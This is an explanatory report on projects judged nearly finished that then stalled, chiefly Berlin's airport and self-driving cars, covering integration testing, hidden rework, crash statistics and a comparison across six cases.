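The people in charge believed they had almost finished. A press release from Berliner Flughäfen (2011), then the airport company's name, quoted its operations chief, Manfred Körtgen, describing the construction as a success story for local businesses even before the opening. The company's annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2011*, lists trial operation from November 2011 to May 2012, followed by the opening in June.

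The company cancelled the opening because the building authority had not approved the terminal's technical systems, according to Landtag Brandenburg's *Tätigkeitsbericht des Sonderausschusses BER* (2021), the report of a state parliament committee that followed the project. Fire protection was the main obstacle. When a detector picks up smoke, a control system has to start the right fans, open some air flaps and close others, and set the automatic doors so that people can get out but smoke can't spread. All of this has to work on emergency power too. The architects had kept chimneys off the roof, so fans had to pull some of the smoke downwards, although hot smoke rises. To save the opening date, the company proposed posting hundreds of people in the terminal to watch for fires and work the doors by hand, but the authority refused.

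The rush to finish had caused some of the defects. From 2010, the builders departed from the normal order of construction to save time, and the company later traced extensive cabling faults to this. The design also kept changing and growing, which made the building more complicated. The company had already postponed the opening once, in June 2010, blaming stricter European security rules and the insolvency of an engineering firm, according to a paper of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament.

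By early 2013, officials still had no dates or costs for repairing many of the faults. Brandenburg's state audit office, the Landesrechnungshof, found that 300 to 350 people were then working on the site, mostly in the terminal's pavilions, with little construction elsewhere. The company finished taking stock of the problems that summer, so it spent part of the delay finding out what was wrong.

The expected opening date moved as follows. October 2015 was only an internal estimate.

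| When | Expected opening | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | 3 June 2012 | 2 years |
| Late 2012 | 27 October 2013 | about 1 year |
| Early 2013 | October 2015 | about 2 years 8 months |
| December 2014 | Second half of 2017 | 2½ to 3 years |
| December 2017 | October 2020 | 2 years 10 months |

Berlin's parliament opened an inquiry in September 2012 and extended it twice to cover further delays and costs. Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Gutachten zu einigen Rechtsfragen* (2018) records that the inquiry adopted its final report on 3 June 2016, exactly four years after the planned opening. The airport opened more than four years after that report.

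### Counting the defects

In October 2015, Berlin's government answered Delius (2015), *BER-Debakel CXXXIX*, a written question from an opposition member of the city's parliament. It reported that the airport company's database held about 91,000 records of defects and unfinished work, and that workers had fully dealt with about 48,000 of them, or 53%. The database was the project's first to hold all such records in one place.

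Each record in the count could describe a defect or an unfinished job, and the total doesn't show how long each would take to resolve. The company had also stopped surveying the site for defects after the technical director who ordered the survey left. The government added that the company alone was responsible for the accuracy of the figures.

More faults appeared in early 2017, when the airport company reported problems with the automatic doors and sprinklers and traced them to a planning error. That December, five and a half years after the planned opening, a committee of Berlin's parliament asked the city's finance ministry, the Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen, how complete the doors and sprinklers were. In *Berichtsauftrag Fertigstellung Sprinkler und Türen* (2018), the ministry asked for more time because the airport company, of which Berlin owned 37%, had not yet supplied the necessary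 investigations.

Press reports usually put the final cost at about €6 billion, compared with roughly €2 billion in early plans, but the stall did not cause the whole increase. Brandenburg's state audit office (Landesrechnungshof) criticised the airport company for planning to soundproof nearby homes to a standard that allowed six noise peaks of 55 decibels during the day. The company planned this despite a 2006 court judgment and objections from the planning authority, so it risked having to pay for better soundproofing even if the airport opened on time.

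Poor management also makes it hard to tell how difficult the remaining work was. The company had four chief executives between 2012 and 2020, and Landtag Brandenburg blames years of delay on changes of managers and contractors as well as on the defects. Better managers might have opened the airport much sooner, but they would still have had to make the fire-protection systems work together.

### Why tests of the whole come last

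An integration test checks whether parts that work separately also work together. It usually comes late because the parts must be in place first. For example, nobody can fully test whether an alarm starts the fans on emergency power until workers have installed and connected the alarm, the fans and the power supply. The faults found in integration tests are therefore often in work that somebody has already reported as done.

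Experts had to inspect twelve groups of technical systems in Berlin's main terminal. Twelve groups form 66 pairs. If each pair had a 99% chance of working together, independently of the others, all 66 would work only about half the time, even if every system had passed its own inspection. In reality some pairs never interact and some faults involve three or more systems, but the example shows why separate inspections are not enough.

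Deutsche Bahn's fire-protection plan for the railway station at the terminal, for example, dated from 2009 and did not match the terminal's plan, which dated from 2012. The airport company and Deutsche Bahn had to settle the conflict in high-level talks. In January 2020, inspectors were still checking the link between the fire alarms in the two buildings.

In autumn 2017, the airport company planned to finish construction in August 2018 and start testing all the systems together the following month. Work on the smoke controls, fire alarms, emergency power and sprinklers took longer. By March 2019, the company considered only the fire alarms critical, and it completed the joint test in early 2020.

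Even if its buildings have been approved, an airport can't open until airlines, ground staff and fire crews have rehearsed their procedures. The company scheduled six months for this from April 2020. It had begun its first trial operation in November 2011, well before the building authority was ready to approve the terminal.

### The 90-90 rule and the 90% syndrome

Programmers have long recognised this pattern. Tom Cargill of Bell Labs came up with the 90-90 rule, a joke that the last 10% of the code takes another 90% of the time. *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science* (Bentley, 1985), a column of short sayings from readers, published it as the "Rule of Credibility". If the rule were literally true, a project planned for ten months would take eighteen, and 90% of the code would be written by the halfway point.

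Bentley told readers to take all the sayings with a grain of salt, but another one in the column suggests why Cargill's might be partly true. Larry Bernstein of Bell Communications Research estimated that a bug takes three times as much effort to find and fix during system testing as when its developer catches it. Once customers are using the program, it takes ten times as much effort as in system testing. On those figures, a team that leaves its bugs for the final tests creates more work for itself at the end of the project.

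The *Ninety-Ninety Rule* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, includes a related law attributed to Douglas Hartree, an early British computer scientist: the time left until a project is finished tends to become constant. This partly describes Berlin's airport. The time left shrank as each expected opening date approached, then grew again when the opening was postponed. In December 2017, the expected opening was slightly further away than it had been in early 2013.

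Researchers call it the 90% syndrome when a software project stays "90% complete" for a long time. Abdel-Hamid (1988) studied it in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* by applying a computer simulation of software development to a NASA project. The simulation used system dynamics, a method that tracks how quantities such as staff numbers and finished work affect one another over time. Lin, Abdel-Hamid and Sherif (1992), in *Software-Engineering Process Simulation Model (SEPS)*, describe a system dynamics model from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that simulates both the development work and managers' decisions. For example, when a project falls behind, managers may hire more programmers, but experienced staff then have to train them, which can delay the project further.

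Abdel-Hamid attributed the syndrome to a combination of managers underestimating the work and being unable to measure progress accurately because so little of it was visible.

Suppose a manager budgets 1,000 working days for a program that will actually take 1,800. Unfinished software is hard to inspect, so she measures progress by the share of the budget her team has used. After 500 days she reports 50%, although the team has done only 28% of the work. After 900 days she reports 90%, when the team has done half. The amount of work left becomes obvious only when the budget is nearly gone. She can't report that the job is finished and doesn't want to report that it has gone backwards, so she may keep reporting something over 90% for the remaining 900 days.

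Either factor alone would do less damage. If the manager's estimate had been right, the days spent would have been a fair measure of progress. If she could have seen the real progress, she would have known after 500 days that the job was only 28% done and could have changed the schedule. Abdel-Hamid's study simulates a single project, so it shows how these two factors can produce the syndrome, but it cannot show how common they are or rule out other causes.

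### Hidden rework

Even a manager who counts finished tasks instead of days can be badly wrong. Hidden rework is work counted as done that contains flaws nobody has found yet. Suppose a team reports all 1,000 tasks in a project as done, but 30% of them are flawed. The project is really 70% complete. If the team's repairs fail at the same rate, the work continues as follows:

| Round | Tasks done or redone | Still flawed | Really complete |
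|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 70% |
| 2 | 300 | 90 | 91% |
| 3 | 90 | 27 | 97.3% |
| 4 | 27 | 8 | 99.2% |

If the rounds continue until nothing is flawed, the team does about 1,430 tasks' worth of work instead of 1,000, or 43% more. The delay can be much worse. If finding the flaws takes a six-month test of the whole system each time, the test takes as long after redoing 27 tasks as after redoing 300. The expected number of flawed tasks falls below one after six rounds. If half of all work is flawed, that takes ten rounds, and the team does twice the original work.

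The example is also optimistic, because each flaw in it affects only one task. If builders put a wall in the wrong place, the cables and pipes that other people attach to it may also have to move.

The consultant Kenneth Cooper built simulations of large development projects around this cycle. In *The Rework Cycle*, Cooper (1993) defined a project's "quality" as the share of work that never needs redoing, and found values from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Commercial software did best, with rework ranging from a little to one and a half times the original work. Rework was roughly half to two and a half times the original work for the design of large construction projects, and typically at least four times for military aerospace projects. Errors usually stayed hidden for a quarter to three quarters of the time scheduled for the original design.

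Cooper's model showed that, under typical conditions, an honest manager might report a project as 90% complete when it was really 75% or 80% complete. The gap was even larger at one of his clients, where about 1,000 people were working on a system that seemed two thirds to three quarters complete. A year later, it seemed to have made no progress or even gone backwards. Cooper's explanation was that the system could have been as little as 30% complete when it was reported as 70% complete. It rose to about 60% during that year, but people found old mistakes about as fast as they finished new work, so the reported figure barely changed.

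Cooper's figures probably exaggerate how much rework an average project needs. He acknowledges that companies seldom call in consultants for projects that are going smoothly, so his sample over-represents difficult ones. His firm also sold this kind of analysis. But the lost year doesn't depend on that average, only on people discovering flaws late.

Some of the trouble at Berlin's airport was hidden rework. Examples include the faulty cables, as well as the sprinklers and automatic doors, where the planning error came to light more than four years after the planned opening. Other delays had different causes, such as the insolvency of an important contractor in 2015 and growing amendments to the building permit.

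### What a percentage counts

A completion percentage usually measures money or effort spent, or parts delivered. Counting parts works well when each part is useful by itself. If builders have finished 90 of 100 houses, 90 families can move in, but a terminal with 90% of its fire-protection system can't admit any passengers.

By December 2019, experts had approved eleven of the twelve groups of systems in Berlin's main terminal, or 92%. That figure was sound by then, but inspectors had checked only about half of the 98 areas in the remaining group, which covered emergency power and lighting. The authority could not approve the terminal without these systems. In 2014, Brandenburg's parliament had complained that the company kept changing how it presented progress, which made it hard to get even a consistent record. Claims that AI is some percentage of the way to general capability raise the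 same question of what the percentage counts.

Counting the remaining defects has a similar weakness. In Bentley's column, Marc Donner of IBM joked that 80% of his bugs were syntax errors, 80% of the rest were trivial logic errors, and 80% of those left were pointer errors, leaving 0.8% that were hard. A programmer with Donner's bugs could fix more than 99% of them and still have all the hard ones left.

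Testing the whole system earlier gives a better measure of progress. One of Cooper's clients kept missing its product release dates. It had encouraged its engineers to finish most of the work before testing an integrated prototype. After Cooper's analysis, the company tested much more, and earlier. Testing cost more, but he reports that total time and cost fell significantly and the release dates became more reliable. The managers found the change "a bit 'scary'" at first, because it revealed mistakes that would otherwise have stayed hidden longer.

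## Self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars could test their cars on public roads from the beginning, whereas the builders of Berlin's airport could not test the whole terminal until almost everything was in place. The road tests often went so well that informed people thought the job was nearly done. A computer steered a minivan across the United States in 1995, but the public could not ride in a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020, when Waymo, Google's sister company, opened its service in Phoenix.

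### Demonstrations from 1995 to 2015

Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University left Pittsburgh on 23 July 1995 and drove to San Diego in nine days. A program called RALPH found the road in video images and steered for more than 98% of the 2,850 miles, according to *No Hands Across America* (2026). RALPH only steered, so the two researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves (CMU Robotics Institute, *Navlab 5*).

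Other groups soon automated more of the driving. Later that year, a German car called VaMP covered more than 1,600 kilometres with a computer controlling both steering and speed, and reached 180 km/h on a free stretch of Autobahn (Dyna-Vision, *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*). In 1997 an American consortium ran automated cars on the car-pool lanes of a San Diego motorway. *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) called that event a proof of technical feasibility.

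Pomerleau's own forecast was fairly cautious. In 2015, he recalled that he and his colleagues had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, and he thought commercial cars were still five or ten years away, according to Carnegie Mellon University. His first forecast was at least five years too early, and his second was about right.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, held three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, the best entrant got about seven miles into a roughly 140-mile desert course. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007, the agency moved the race to the streets of a disused air base, where the vehicles drove among other traffic, and six of the 11 finalists completed it. Google hired several of the leading competitors and started its own project, which became Waymo, in 2009.

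Around 2014, a friend gave Andrej Karpathy a ride through Palo Alto in a self-driving car. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the drive was perfect and that he had thought the technology was very close. He led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022.

In 2015, the parts supplier Delphi sent a car 3,400 miles across the US. The car drove itself 99% of the time, and people took over only in very tricky situations such as construction zones (Durbin, 2015, *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*). That percentage was about one point higher than the 1995 result, though the computer now did much more of the driving.

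### What people expected, and what happened

By then, several companies had gone much further than Pomerleau:

| Date | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years |
| 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | His 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence in four and a half years |
| 2016 | Ford | A ride service using cars without steering wheels in 2021 |
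| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides by 2021 |
| 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 |
| 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 |

None of these forecasts came true on time. Most of the people who made them were raising money or selling cars, which is a reason to discount them. But Urmson knew the technology as well as anyone, and Karpathy had nothing to sell when he took his ride. Waymo also backed its optimism with contracts in 2018 to buy up to 62,000 minivans from Chrysler and up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar. In November 2026 its whole fleet was about 4,000 vehicles, according to the investment-research site Sacra.

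Uber's self-driving project, one of the largest, ended after a fatal crash. One night in March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. The safety driver was looking at her phone. In December 2020, Uber announced that it would give its self-driving unit to another company, Aurora.

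Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California permits in October 2023. A human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her in front of a Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The software then misjudged the collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Regulators also accused the company of withholding part of the video of the incident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

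These crashes show different kinds of unfinished work. People cross roads away from crossings every day, so Uber's software had failed at something basic. The San Francisco accident involved a chain of events that few drivers ever face. Lost trust also contributed heavily to Cruise's closure, since Waymo continued to carry paying passengers in the same city.

### Why a good ride proves so little

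Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 4.06 crashes per million miles that they would normally report to the police, or one every 246,000 miles (Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*). Imagine a self-driving car that crashes about 25 times as often, once every 10,000 miles. If crashes occur at random, the chance that it completes *m* miles without one is

*e*^(−*m*/10,000).

Even a car this bad would have a 99.9% chance of completing a ten-mile ride without a problem, and a 71% chance of completing Delphi's 3,400-mile trip across the continent without one.

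The long crossings were also much easier than a random sample of driving, because they were mostly on motorways and the people on board took over when things got difficult. Excluding the construction zones from Delphi's trip left out some of the rare situations that the car would eventually have to handle.

A large fleet often encounters events that are rare for any one driver. Waymo equates its first 270 million driverless miles to more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, and it now adds about 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, an event that a typical driver experiences once in a lifetime happens to the fleet about four times a week.

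Rare situations can also affect many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Testing a single car at a dead traffic light, however many times, would not have revealed the problem.

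### How many miles would be enough

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is therefore

*R* = 1 − 0.0000000109.

The chance of getting through *n* miles without a death is *R*ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the human one, its clean record has to be so long that a fleet at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of matching it. Setting *R*ⁿ to 0.05 gives

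*n* = ln 0.05 / ln *R* ≈ 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That is three times the average distance between deaths with human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock expected to need 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

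Injury rates are much easier to test. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives 3.9 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish their cars' safety by test-driving alone before selling them, at least for deaths.

The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people. This raises the requirement slightly, to about 290 million miles, but doesn't change the conclusion. A larger limitation is that the figure applies to testing before release. Waymo drove most of its driverless miles in service, and by the end of June 2026 it had reached 271.3 million, almost exactly RAND's original figure.

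This does not mean Waymo has nearly passed RAND's test. Its vehicles have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The company also changed its software many times over those miles, and the city streets it drives on differ from the mix of roads used to calculate the national average. Waymo itself says it has not driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

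Demonstrating a higher level of safety requires even longer tests. To show that its death rate is at most a tenth of the rate for human-driven cars, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death.

### The march of nines

Karpathy attributes the delay to a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and each further nine takes as much work as the last. He told Patel that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. He says the gap between demonstration and product is especially large where failures have serious consequences. His experience at Tesla is part of why he expects AGI to take about a decade.

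If his rule is right, progress should look steady when counted in nines. The longest public record is in the reports that California requires from companies testing with a safety driver. They count disengagements, meaning occasions when the driver or the software switched off automatic driving. These are Waymo's approximate figures:

| Year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 5,100 |
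| 2017 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,000 |
| 2019 | 13,200 |
| 2020 | 29,900 |
| 2021 | 8,000 |

Waymo gained almost one nine of reliability between 2015 and 2018, where one nine is a tenfold drop in the failure rate, and another 0.4 nines by 2020. It then lost more than half a nine in one year, probably because it had moved much of its testing to San Francisco's harder streets.

The disengagement reports are a poor test of Karpathy's rule. Companies decide which disengagements to count and where to drive, and a cautious safety driver adds disengagements even when the car is driving well. The reports also leave out Waymo's driverless miles in Arizona. Karpathy's rule is about how much work each nine of reliability takes, not how much time, so a company that keeps hiring should reach each nine faster than the last. Neither Waymo nor Tesla publishes how much work a nine took.

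The rule also depends on what counts as a failure. In California, Waymo's cars get help from a remote worker about once every 206 miles, so about 99.5% of miles need no help, which is a little over two nines. A crash with a reported injury happens about once every 1.5 million miles, which is more than six nines. A car that stops and waits for help counts as a failure by the first measure, even though stopping may have prevented an injury.

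Waymo's crash record has not improved steadily either. Its rate of crashes with any reported injury was 82% lower than that of human drivers at 170 million miles, and still 82% lower at 220 million and 271 million. One reason may be that other people cause many of the remaining crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and better driving by the car in front can prevent only some of those.

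### Waymo's service in late 2026

Waymo grew very quickly for about three years. The counts come from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, from Oh, in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and from the forecasting company FutureSearch:

| Date | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 |
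| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" |

Waymo's weekly rides doubled about every six months until March 2026. At that pace they would have reached a million in the autumn, and the company's *2025 year in review* (2025) set a million as the target for the end of 2026. But the published figure has hardly moved since spring.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses California's more detailed data. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months from May, and weekly rides in the state fell to about 288,000 in July and August. They recovered to a record 357,000 in September, only 8% above the April peak.

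The cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and the share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand or that the cars may have been preparing for new territory, but the data can't confirm either explanation. Sacra estimates that Waymo's annualized revenue was $355 million in February, when the company raised $16 billion. Karpathy's complaint that robotaxis are not yet economical still looks reasonable.

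The number of cities Waymo serves has grown faster than its number of rides. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* put the total at 15 in November. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* reports that Madrid is due to follow in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

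### How safe the cars are

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Its cars had about three crashes involving a serious injury or a death in 271.3 million miles, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The human figures come from police records in the same counties, weighted by Waymo towards the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo counts all of its own crashes, regardless of who was at fault. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be smaller, but still 74%.

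The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities in it get hardly any snow. It also measures Waymo against all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addressed this in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix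 to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall result is based on only 64 crashes, but it is strong evidence from outside the company that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers.

Crash statistics leave out other problems with self-driving cars. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and such incidents rarely appear in the federal data (The Verge Today, 2026).

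Waymo has also recalled its software several times. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software mispredicted its path. Two human drivers would probably not have made the same mistake, but Waymo could fix every car with one update, which is impossible with human drivers. Updates do not always work the first time, however. Waymo issued another recall in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses, and Austin's school district said this had continued after an earlier fix.

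Remote workers still help often. They dealt with 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides. Waymo says the workers give the car information about an unusual situation and the software still does the driving. Karpathy says companies have not removed the person, only "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". But at one stop every 206 miles, one worker can presumably look after many cars, while a safety driver could look after only one.

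### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat. By the following spring, only a limited number of its cars there ran without one, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Tesla relies on cameras, without the laser scanners and detailed street maps that Waymo uses. Karpathy considers Tesla's approach more scalable, though he used to lead it. If he is right, Tesla should eventually be able to enter new cities faster than Waymo, but so far it has been much slower to run cars without an employee inside.

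Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco in a vehicle with no steering wheel. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reached that April. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in Chinese cities and have expanded to the Gulf. These companies' safety is hard to compare with Waymo's. Calculating a crash rate requires driverless mileage, and IIHS found that Waymo was the only American operator to publish its own.

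### What made growth possible

Waymo's cars could give a faultless ride by 2014, but did not reach 10,000 rides a week until 2023. One change in that time was that neural networks took over more of the work of recognising objects and predicting what other road users would do, as they had in translation. Patel suggested to Karpathy that robust perception had taken much of the decade, and that a car with some common sense would not need special training to handle a person waving traffic down the road.

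Waymo also made the problem smaller. It chose which streets to serve and mapped them in advance. When a car could not work out what to do, it could stop and get remote help. Before carrying passengers, Waymo therefore only had to make sure that its cars recognised most rare situations and stopped safely, rather than solve every one. Waymo credits remote assistance with helping it expand.

Regulators and money mattered too. In August 2023, California allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and rides rose fivefold between May 2023 and May 2024. In some cities, Waymo can now go from first mapping the streets to offering paid rides in months, but it takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis (Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026)). These factors all improved over the same few years,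 so outsiders can't say how much each contributed.

### Solved within a map, or unsolved

Engineers call a car Level 4 if it can drive itself under certain conditions and Level 5 if it can drive itself anywhere a person could. Waymo's cars are Level 4. No Level 5 cars exist, as IIHS points out.

One can reasonably call driving solved within the areas Waymo serves. Passengers in 15 cities ride with nobody at the wheel, and they are less likely to be in an injury crash than they would be with a human driver. The limited service area doesn't undermine this claim, since a human taxi driver who knows only one city is still a competent driver.

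Karpathy thinks this counts self-driving as finished too early. He defines self-driving as a world in which people no longer need a driving licence, and he said in October 2025 that the technology was "nowhere near done". The scale of current use supports his view, since Waymo's cars cover about one in every 15,000 of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has a different objection. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies with millions of hours of recorded driving still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. He takes this as a sign that current systems lack the understanding of the world that a teenager has before the first lesson. He may be right, but his comparison is about how efficiently the cars learn, and a car that learned inefficiently can still be safer than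 the teenager.

The two readings would converge if each new area took less work than the one before. Waymo opened in four cities between 2020 and 2024 and in 11 more by November 2026, so the work per city has probably fallen, although the company also had more money and staff. The work may not fall in the same way for country roads. They cost money to map and bring in few passengers, and a car without a mobile signal can't contact a remote worker. Evidence on driving in snow is also lacking, but Denver, where public service began in September, should soon provide some.

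## What the six cases share and where they differ

Whether self-driving cars are finished depends on which roads count, and several of the other projects also have more than one reasonable definition of "finished". The table measures each stall against the goal people had in mind when they judged the project nearly done, and gives two stall lengths where two goals were common. Fusion has two rows because laser and magnetic machines stalled separately.

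| Project | Judged nearly done | What was missing | Length of the stall | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Late 1950s | Knowledge of the world | Nearly 50 years to a widely used general system, over 60 to a translator's standard in some languages | Programs that learn from text replaced hand-written rules |
| Laser fusion (NIF) | Before 2012 | An implosion that behaved as the simulations predicted | 10 years | Gain above 1 in December 2022 |
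| Magnetic fusion | 1980s, for breakeven only | A larger machine or stronger magnets | About 40 years so far | Best gain still 0.63, from 1997 |
| Human genome | 2003 | Reads long enough to span repeats | 19 years, 20 with the Y chromosome | Long-read sequencing |
| EUV light source | Around 2010 | About 20 times more power | About 8 years | Volume production in 2019 |
| Berlin's airport | 2012 | Fire protection that worked as a whole | 8 years 5 months | Opened in October 2020 |
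| Self-driving cars | About 2015 | Safe handling of rare situations | 5 years to a public driverless service, 11 so far for driving anywhere | Paid rides in 15 cities |

NIF, the EUV source and the airport each took eight to ten extra years. In all three, one organisation was responsible for most of the job and had a definite target, such as producing 100 wafers an hour or getting a building permit. After 2003 nobody was responsible for the genome's missing 9%, and after the ALPAC report hardly anyone in the United States would pay for machine translation research. Those two stalls lasted much longer. With so few cases, the pattern could be a coincidence.

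### What caused the delays

Machine translation stalled mainly because its rule-based method could not produce good translations, so people could not use progress with that method to predict when translation would become good.

The genome and the EUV source both had sound methods but lacked a tool or component. Every improvement to the tin plasma brought the EUV source closer to its target, so once engineers understood the plasma, they could reasonably forecast when the source would be ready. By contrast, more reads from the machines of 2003 could not resolve the genome's long repeats, so nobody could have predicted when the genome would be finished before long reads existed.

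Self-driving cars stalled for so long because the rare events they had to handle were also dangerous. Translation programs also have to handle unusual sentences, but someone who reads a garbled translation of a website usually loses only a minute. Google could therefore release a mediocre translator in 2006 and improve it in public. A mediocre self-driving car would kill people, so its failure rate has to be several orders of magnitude lower before a company can sell it.

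At Berlin's airport, many faults came to light only when engineers tried to make the systems work together.

Fusion researchers ran into obstacles that appear only at full scale. They could not predict from small machines how a large plasma would leak heat, or from NIF's simulations how a real capsule would implode. Waymo had a similar surprise when a power cut in San Francisco caused many cars to request help at once. But Waymo learned about that problem in an evening, whereas fusion researchers may have to build a new tokamak to discover a comparable one.

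Most of the projects had more than one of these problems. Raising the EUV source's power also made it harder to keep tin off the mirror, which is a problem of scale. Bad management and insolvent contractors delayed the airport, and lack of money held back tokamaks. Each project is grouped above by the problem that seems to explain most of its delay.

### New methods, money and narrower goals

A new method ended the stall in machine translation, and a new tool ended the stall in sequencing the genome. Money was the biggest factor in ending the stall for the EUV source. NIF also had funding, but it still needed a decade of experiments.

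Other developers made a useful product by narrowing their goal. METEO's developers had it translate only weather forecasts, and Waymo drives only on streets it has chosen. Of the two, only Waymo's approach seems to lead back towards the original goal, because its limited service produces revenue and driving data that it can use in the next city.

Berlin's airport company tried to narrow its goal too, by proposing to have people watch for fires, but the building authority refused. The company eventually opened the airport by repairing the systems until they passed. Waymo also relies on people to cover what its software can't do, and California allows it. The difference is reasonable, since waiting for help is usually safe in a stopped car but not in a terminal filling with smoke.

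### How "done" changed

In several of the cases, whether the project has succeeded, and when, depends on the definition of success. The Human Genome Project finished early by its own 1998 definition, but sequencing every letter took another 20 years. NIF achieved ignition in 2021 or 2022, depending on the definition, and is nowhere near producing more electricity than it uses. Self-driving cars arrived in 2020 if a service within a mapped area counts, but not if they must allow people to give up their driving licences.

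All of these definitions are defensible, and the genome project published its own in advance. But people can adopt an easier definition after missing a harder one, which makes a stall look like a success. The fairest approach is to judge each forecast by the goal it stated. Chris Urmson hoped in 2015 that his son would never need a driving licence, so the opening of a taxi service in Phoenix did not make him right. Sergey Brin said only that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years, and by that standard his forecast was about three years too early.

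### Projects that finished quickly

The six cases can show why projects stall but not how often, because this report selected them for having stalled. Suppose informed people call 1,000 projects nearly finished, and 950 are done within two years. Anyone collecting famous stalls will choose from the other 50. If the same 50 had stalled out of only 100 projects, the same six examples might turn up, although the chance of a stall would be 50% instead of 5%.

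Quick finishes are easy to find. Astronauts landed on the moon in 1969, within the deadline President Kennedy set in 1961. The six histories also include some, such as the EUV source's increase from 100 to 250 watts and the sequencing of most of the genome between 1998 and 2003.

Informed people also overestimate how long the last stage will take. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that computers might need another ten years to beat the best players on equal terms. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

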